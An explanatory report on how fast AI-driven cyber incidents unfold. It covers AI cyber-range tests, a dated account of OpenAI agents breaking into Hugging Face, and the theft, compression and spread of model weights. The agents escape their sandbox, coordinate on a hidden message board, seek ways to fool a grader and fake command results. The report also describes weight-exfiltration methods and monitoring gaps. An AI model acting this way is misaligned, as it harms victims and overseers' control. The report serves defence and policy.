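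The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and AISI had given the models their initial access.

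The second of these publications also estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest models it tested were ahead of that trend. Length here means the time a human expert would need, so the trend describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can handle. An AI may take much less or much more than twelve hours to finish a "twelve-hour" task.

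A harder test followed in December, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If real networks were as easy to break into, an attacker could make a thousand attempts for $50,000 and run many of them on the same afternoon.

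Real networks would probably be harder to attack than AISI's test network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved all of the network attack challenges but only 52% of those on evading detection, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. Alert defenders could still stop these models, or at least slow them down.

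A company can also ban an attacker it notices using its model. This safeguard is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test by AISI and its American counterpart in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The best closed models do much better, but Moonshot AI could not ban an attacker who was running a copy of its model on private computers.

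### One break-in or a whole campaign

A government that learns of an intrusion on the day it starts has at most a few hours before the attackers get what they came for. The victim's own defences can act in that time, and the AI company can too if it recognises the attacker, but OpenAI took days to do that after the break-in at Hugging Face. Two foreign ministries could not agree on anything useful so quickly. Stolen data cannot be recalled, so the theft becomes irreversible when the copy leaves the network.

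Campaigns last much longer. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that stole credentials from an AI supplier and then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one method slightly for each. The group wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

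The value of a warning depends on how many targets remain when it arrives. If each attacker had worked at a steady pace, the criminals would have started on a new company about every three hours. A warning that took a day to reach the other companies would have come in time for about 22 of the 30, and one that took a week would have come too late for all of them. The hacktivist would have started on a new target about every 17 hours, so a warning that took a week would still have come in time for 32 of the 42.

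A warning is most useful if the attackers keep using the same method. A good description of the method that the criminals reused would have helped defenders stop them. A Russian espionage group in the same report would have been harder to stop this way, because its agents monitored whether security products recognised its tools and rebuilt any that were recognised. Details of a particular tool might then be out of date before they reached another country. Advice on the underlying weaknesses should last longer, and most of these are old. None of the operations in Anthropic's report relied on an entirely new technique. In late November the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and it says these did not rely on entirely new techniques either (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

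People also remain in charge of most campaigns. In Anthropic's cases, they still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Police can arrest these people, and governments can put pressure on a state that employs or shelters them. Both responses take weeks or months, but an espionage group that plans to stay in its victims' networks for 122 days will still be there.

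So governments mainly have to respond to the campaign and leave individual break-ins to the victims and to defences already in place. The exception is an intrusion meant to damage something many people depend on, such as a power supply or a hospital system. A single break-in could then be an emergency, with only hours between entry and harm. Criminals already make recovery harder by destroying their victims' backups, and Mythos Preview's success at Cooling Tower suggests that AI agents could learn to attack industrial equipment as well. A second government would hear of such an attack too late to prevent the first blackout, but it could still help with repairs or protect its own power stations.

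## A timed case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI chose a hacking target without instruction from anyone, whereas people chose the targets in the campaigns that Anthropic uncovered. The agents were taking a hacking test on OpenAI's research network, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for ways to cheat. This is the best-documented AI emergency so far. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published dated accounts, and outside reviewers analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, so much of the event can be timed to the hour.

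### Two months of build-up

Willison's (2026) timeline, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, begins on 7 May, when OpenAI started a training run for an experimental model. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes an unintended act on 8 May. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the server.

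On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for another task left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, so the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone. By 26 May, the agents had learned, partly from the board, how to make the server fetch material from the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server.

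Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and it stopped working. OpenAI's responders discovered the administrator-level break-in on 5 July. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the message board wiped. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### From the restart to the lockout

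Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events of the following week. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The first agents in their data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

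In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw, and some of the tasks seem impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days, which gave them time to look for another way to pass.

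On the evening of 8 July, one of OpenAI's agents started a new message board, using folder names as messages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted there, so the number had doubled about every half hour on average. Over the next three hours it rose by less than half, to 76. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches. In all, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started all of these agents itself, so its launches limited how large the group could become.

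Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the paper that describes the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's grader did no such thing. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how it worked. The attack went through these steps, with times in UTC:

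- 10 July, 09:41: an agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them on the board.
- 11 July, 04:38: a malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server return internal information, including credentials.
- 11 July, 16:07: an agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server.
- 12 July, early morning: agents have administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system.
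- 13 July, 00:50: agents download private source code.
- 13 July, later: Hugging Face locks the agents out.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server at 16:07 on 11 July to wide control in under 13 hours. Counted from 04:38, when the first credentials leaked, they took up to a day. An expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* called the 13 hours "a massive shift in offensive capabilities". The ShinyHunters extortionists had already taken over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but the agents' lack of human direction was unprecedented.

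Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. That day was a Saturday, and the weekend probably delayed Hugging Face's response. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

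The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since none of the agents had mentioned that their budgets were about to run out. If the coordinators had kept running until the lockout, they might have done considerably more damage.

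### Four days from disclosure to attribution

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but Hugging Face could not name the model behind them. It had first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

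On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research network. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about this intrusion at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the test at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in one of OpenAI's cloud clusters.

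The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Attribution took four days from the disclosure, but a single exchange of technical details settled it. If the companies had compared server names and stolen credentials on 17 July, they might have made the match that day, though Hugging Face may not yet have found all of its evidence.

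| Clock | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the training run to the first unintended act | 7 May | 8 May | 1 day |
| Start of the training run to entry into Hugging Face's production systems | 7 May | 11 July | 65 days |
| First agents after the restart to the same entry | 7 July | 11 July | About 80 hours |
| First command on a Hugging Face server to wide control | 11 July | 12 July | Under 13 hours |
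| Entry to lockout | 11 July | 13 July | About 2½ days |
| First sighting by OpenAI staff to attribution | Late May | 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to attribution | 16 July | 20 July | 4 days |

Hugging Face had no response window for the stolen data, because copies had left its systems before anybody noticed the intruders. OpenAI had a window of more than six weeks, from when its staff first saw the problem until the first theft, but it didn't know it had one.

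### When did it begin?

In September, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Other researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents were testing the network for ways in. OpenAI had already reported that an agent used an exposed credential on 13 May to look for a biology file, but the researchers said the probing went further than that.

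Measured from the start of the training run, onset took six days if it ended with the first misuse of an outsider's account, as OpenAI's report implied, or 65 days if it ended with the entry into Hugging Face's production systems. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the May probing led to a breach or belonged to the July attack, so it would be wrong to say that the intrusion itself took two months. The finding matters more as a missed warning, because an alarm at Hugging Face or OpenAI on 13 May would have come 59 days before the serious damage. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probing then could have prevented the later attack.

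The start of the incident is now dated earlier than in the first reports. In July, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. In OpenAI's later chronology, the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, more than eleven days before the alarm on 19 July, after earlier activity in May and June. It also lists a stray file that agents wrote to the package server on 20 April, before the training run of 7 May began. Officials who hear of an AI emergency on the day it becomes public should expect it to have begun earlier than first reported.

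### What would have shortened it

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. These findings were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage.

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Hacking may not have looked alarming because the test was meant to make agents hack.

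The last chance came with the outage of 4 July. OpenAI believed that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the repair closed only the holes that the responders had found. It held for less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and then agents found another way through.

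The agents still had a shared server, impossible tasks and large budgets. Wiping the board destroyed their notes, but OpenAI had trained the model while agents were using the earlier board and the server's route to the internet. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that they did so more often over the course of one training run. New agents could therefore look for more vulnerabilities even without the earlier notes.

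Much cruder measures finally worked. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the agents off from the package server. Neither step required knowing which flaw the agents would use next, so OpenAI could have taken both on 27 June. Pausing one test for a few weeks would have harmed OpenAI far less than the incident did.

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor the written reasoning of agents in such tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Even so, a day would be plenty of time if somebody acted on the alarm.

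Nobody stopped the test after the alarm on 27 June, so OpenAI's new rule for severe alarms seems more important than the monitor. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a test kept running until somebody found a good enough reason to stop it. The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, when it is harder to gather the people who could provide that reason. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

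### The cost of repair

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired outside investigators. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, roughly one third of Hugging Face's systems needed rebuilding, but the company's disclosure does not give this figure. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. Neither OpenAI's reports nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives the cost of the repairs.

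OpenAI has not published the full cost of the incident, referring only to "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August, more than five weeks after the discovery, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, so the incident doesn't account for the whole delay. The only published figure covers a small part of the investigation. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free.

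Most of the harm was repairable, because the agents copied far more than they destroyed. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But it couldn't undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had placed in public datasets.

### What one incident can show

The case shows that AI agents can carry out a serious intrusion without human direction, and that a competent developer can see the signs for weeks without understanding them. It can't show how often such intrusions happen. It came to light partly because the agents' activity crashed a server and their victim went public. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in at least one other incident only when outsiders told it, so less noticeable cases may well be missing from the record.

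The long build-up may also be a poor guide to how fast the next event unfolds, because much of it passed while OpenAI was still training the model. Once the model existed, new agents with an empty message board needed about 80 hours to get from launch to Hugging Face's production systems. Someone who already had such a model, whether its developer or a thief, might skip the two months of build-up. They would need a lot of computing power, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. They would also need to run the agents without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

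The agents did not appear to intend harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*) that they were cheating at a task rather than running amok. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira likewise said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A hostile AI with the same access on the morning of 12 July could have started wiping data at once, and Hugging Face did not lock the agents out until the following day. The point of irreversibility could then have come within a day of the first foothold, and how much data survived would have depended on backups.

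A hostile AI would also have a reason to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked command results. The experiments were small, and whenever the agents explained their motive, it was to deceive the automated grader. An AI that used the same trick against human investigators could stay hidden for longer. A more capable AI would probably also complete the intrusion faster, so defenders might have less time to stop it and take longer to discover it.

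The evidence is weakest for May and June, when the chronology rests mainly on OpenAI's own account, to which Wiedermann-Moeller has already added. Wijk and colleagues worked almost entirely with data from 7 July onwards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

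Governments could have done little during the intrusion. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but until 20 July nobody could have told them whose agents were responsible. Only OpenAI could have given an earlier warning. It had seen parts of the problem in May and June but had not recognised a danger to anyone else.

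## How fast stolen or leaked model weights spread and are misused

OpenAI could end the Hugging Face incident by shutting down its own agents, because they ran on its computers. It could not shut down a model that somebody else was running from their own copy of the weights. According to RAND, a US research organisation, an attacker who stole the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Google DeepMind (2025) says that anyone with access to the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards.

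Stolen weights cause harm only after someone has copied them from the developer's systems, perhaps passed them on, run the model and misused it. The copying can take only hours, and after that nobody can be sure of recovering the weights. The harm may follow weeks or months later, and investigators may never trace it to the theft.

### Copying the weights out

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes up very roughly a terabyte. Sending a file that size over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, or less if the thief can compress it first.

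| Outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 25 days | About 6 days |

Compression on this scale may be realistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a company's compressed model has to run quickly, whereas a thief only has to be able to rebuild the model later. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, then repairs most of the damage with a short round of retraining. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) 16-fold, and it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original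 training.

They suggest that larger models could shrink 100-fold or more. For the largest model they examined, though, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether a rebuilt model still worked well. Companies also often store their models at half or a quarter of full size. A thief who takes a quarter-size file can expect a 16-fold method to shrink it only about fourfold more, which would still leave 25 days of copying under the 10-gigabyte cap.

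The longer a thief takes to copy a model's weights, the more likely somebody is to notice. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 5%, a 100-day theft succeeds less than 1% of the time, a 25-day theft 28% of the time and a six-day theft about 73% of the time. Part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so defenders who notice on the last day can still prevent most of the loss. Defenders also partly control how long the copying takes, and therefore how long they have to respond.

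### Which developers limit outgoing data

If a company caps the data leaving a data centre at 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the break-in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes this argument and looks for ways to lower the cap without cutting off paying customers. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its model's answers and leave a thief less room to hide stolen weights. The most capable model might also send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the data centre, which would write the full text.

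Anthropic says it uses such limits. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights and can block unusual traffic. It didn't say what the limits were. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests they weren't yet low enough.

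Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and blocks outside connections unless somebody approves them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also strengthened the encryption of its weights during Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further isolation of its research systems but mentions no cap on the volume of data transferred. Blocking a connection stops a theft completely if the block holds, but OpenAI's agents had found several unapproved routes. If a thief finds an approved route, only a cap on that route would slow the copying.

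A network cap also has to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, infers from where customers can use Claude that its weights sit in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A network cap also can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Anthropic tries to prevent that by requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. But sophisticated insiders and attackers working for states are the thieves most likely to succeed, and Anthropic's security report for Opus 4 says these protections do not cover them.

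Companies still seem to think their model weights need better security. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that protecting the weights better was one of the two main reasons and that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

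The best record of what happens once weights are out comes from LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023. Meta had published the software that ran it but kept control of the weights. Its control lasted a week:

- 24 February: Meta starts taking requests for access, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.
- 3 March: the weights are public, according to Manson, in *LLaMA Timeline*. A user of the forum 4chan had posted a link to a torrent, a file that people download in pieces from each other.
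- 4 March: a user reports running the smallest version on his own hardware, in a post quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*.
- 10 March: the programmer Georgi Gerganov releases llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on a laptop. The program cut the smallest version to 4 gigabytes, as Willison reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*.
- 16 March: Willison links to instructions for retraining LLaMA to follow orders, a job of a few hours on rented chips.

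The leak took seven days, the first outside use took one more, and the version for ordinary computers took another six. LLaMA was small even then, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta's published software saved the users a lot of work.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. The file was already compressed, so anyone with a powerful home computer could run it the day it appeared.

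People authorized to hold the weights leaked Mistral's model and probably LLaMA too, so neither case shows how long a break-in would take. The cases also show little about harm. *Runaway LLaMA* describes the chatbot BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech, but the engineer who built it said he had downloaded his copy of the model legitimately, so he could have built it without a leak.

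### How altered copies multiply

Much more data exists on models that companies release openly. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, and other people remove that training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models modified in this way on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, in compressed formats that suit home computers.

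Removing a model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of its internals. In late 2025, a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. At that pace, removing safeguards would hardly delay a thief, at least for models whose architecture such tools can handle.

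*Runaway LLaMA* and Willison date individual steps to the day, but the larger surveys count by month or quarter, so they can't show whether the first altered copy of a new model typically appears after a day or two weeks. They do show that the overall supply has grown over months. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that 42 new uncensored models appeared on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, so the monthly number doubled roughly every five months.

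*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also reports that the 11,598 uncensored models it found averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. The typical model probably had far fewer. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of the 714,018 models on Hugging Face accounted for 80% of all downloads. One person or program can also download the same model many times. Most alteration is innocent, too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models retrained on examples of a task, and another 16% to models trained further on general text.

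Models can be widely available before many people use them. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications built on uncensored models and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious, including malware generators and fraud tools. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command. Plenty of models were already available, but people apparently built more once they became easier to install. An AI model classified the applications and nobody checked its work against human judgments, so the one-quarter figure is rough. It also reflects what developers designed their tools to do, which may be much more than anyone has done with them.

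### Attempts to take weights back

No one is known to have removed every copy of a model's weights after a public leak. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted LLaMA, but the torrent had no central host that could remove it. The files contained a code that could have identified the leaker, yet Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had taken no visible action after several days and that the torrent still worked. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a fairly permissive licence, which left little reason to hunt for copies of the old one. When a Mistral model leaked, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral and didn't demand that the model be taken down.

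Removing a model from a big platform is a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The account Triangle104 had published 936 repackaged uncensored models before it and its models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of them persist, according to 10a Labs. Three accounts, including Triangle104, had made 52% of all the repackaged copies. Action against such accounts could slow the supply of new models in convenient formats, though it would not retrieve those already released.

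Watermarks hidden in a model's weights would let a developer prove that the model came from its servers and perhaps work out which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested such watermarks and found that they survive reasonably well when a thief alters the weights. But the developer needs to get hold of the suspect weights to check them, and a careful thief would never release them.

The best chance of recovering every copy of stolen weights is probably when a single thief holds them, has not yet shared them, and is within reach of the police. Officers could seize the drives, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. A foreign intelligence service would not hand over its drives.

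Unauthorised use of a model on the developer's own servers is far easier to stop than misuse of leaked weights. In April 2026, members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) says they had reportedly guessed where to find it. They kept using it, though reportedly not for hacking. Despite the second headline, neither account suggests that they copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Governments can also order developers to restrict access to hosted models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.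 By contrast, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download, it acknowledged that it could neither add safeguards to them later nor revoke access.

### What slows misuse

A thief first needs hardware to run the model. One user ran the largest LLaMA on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. A terabyte of weights would fill 13 such chips, and running the model would take additional memory. A criminal group could rent that many chips, and compression would reduce the number needed. An attack on the scale of OpenAI's runaway test would take far more chips, and a cloud company might question a new customer requesting that many at once.

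The thief also has to know how to run the model. LLaMA's users had Meta's software, but the thief of a closed model would have to steal or rebuild the program that runs it. A rival AI company could probably do this in days or weeks. A lone criminal might never manage it, and would find it easier to download a free model that came with instructions. 10a Labs found that 41% of uncensored models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, so most hobbyists were working with models far below the frontier.

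States have the hardware and skill to use a stolen model, but also strong reasons to keep it secret. Publishing it would give it to their rivals and reveal to the victim which security flaw to fix. A state could instead let its hackers use the model, or its researchers study it to improve their own. The victims would then see only more break-ins or a better foreign model, neither of which proves a theft. US agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require stealing its weights. If a foreign model suddenly improved, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its makers had used theft, distillation or their own research.

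These delays are common but not inevitable. A state that already had the chips and software ready could copy a terabyte in 2.2 hours over a fast connection and have the model running that afternoon. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the UK government's test network took a little over five hours, so the first attack with a stolen model of that kind could succeed within a day of the theft. A model that copied out its own weights would face the same transfer times and need the same hardware. When harm takes weeks or months, it is because the thief was unprepared or chose to wait, and defenders can't count on either.

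A slow transfer is less useful to the thief, however, because open models catch up with the stolen one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Amodei likewise says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A transfer that lasted a year would therefore deliver roughly what the thief could by then download for free. To make a one-terabyte transfer take that long, defenders would have to cap outgoing data at about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or less if the thief compressed the file. The short lead also limits how much difference a theft makes, since the thief gains only the months by which the model is ahead. Those months could still be very dangerous if defenders needed them to repair flaws that the model can find.

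### Public leaks and secret thefts compared

No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known, but one could have happened without becoming public. A theft of documents from Google gives some idea of how long one could stay hidden. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. According to US prosecutors, he began copying files in May 2022, and Google discovered it 19 months later, in December 2023. The same talk argues that AI companies cannot yet protect themselves against a state that makes them a priority target.

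| Clock | Public leak | Secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Copying out | Minutes to hours, if an insider already has permission to download | Hours on an open connection, weeks or months under a strict cap |
| Passing on | Hours to days, to anyone | Possibly never |
| Getting it to run | One day for the smallest LLaMA, a week for laptops | Hours if the thief has prepared, otherwise days to weeks |
| Detection by the developer | Usually within days | Months, or never |
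| Loss of control | When strangers start downloading | When the last part of the file leaves |
| First harm | Days for crude misuse, probably weeks or longer for anything serious | From the same day to never, and hard to trace |

The entries for secret theft are mostly estimates, because the only well-dated cases are leaks of weak models. Secret theft may be more dangerous than a leak, even though a leak gives thousands of people the weights. Everyone learns of a leak at once, so software companies can rush out fixes and potential victims can prepare. A secret theft leaves the weights with one holder, who is probably more capable and whose victims get no warning.

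Leaked hacking tools are the closest precedent for the time between a leak and serious harm. On 14 April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry, a worm that used one of them, struck four weeks later, and NotPetya followed six and a half weeks after that. Nobody could take the tools back, but organisations could fix the flaw that WannaCry exploited by installing a patch. Microsoft had released it a month before the leak, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

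A government that hears of stolen weights could use the time in the same way. It would be too late to stop the copying, but it could warn the likely targets, help them find and fix the flaws the model would exploit, and ask cloud companies to look out for the thief. This works only if the developer notices the theft and tells somebody before there are victims. The law may not require such an early report, since California's reporting rule covers stolen weights only if the theft has led to death or injury.

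## How fast a population of rogue AI agents could grow

Somebody who steals a model has to find chips to run it on. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers AI agents that find the chips themselves. Such agents would be rogue, meaning that they run outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for them. In METR's scenario, they repeat a loop:

1. They obtain a copy of their own weights through a theft, a leak or an open release.
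2. They earn or steal money, or take over computing power directly.
3. They use it to run more copies, which go back to step 2.

METR found no decisive barrier to this loop and thought that agents could hide from the authorities by spreading across many small groups of chips. A person might start the loop on purpose, as criminals release computer worms today, or an AI might start it unprompted. Nobody has reported such a self-sustaining population. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of their developers' systems and into other people's, but a full escape remains hypothetical.

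### Can agents copy themselves yet?

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping hold of the machines for long periods. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts can meet it. No model got past the identity check, and the models struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that no model could yet manage every part of replication.

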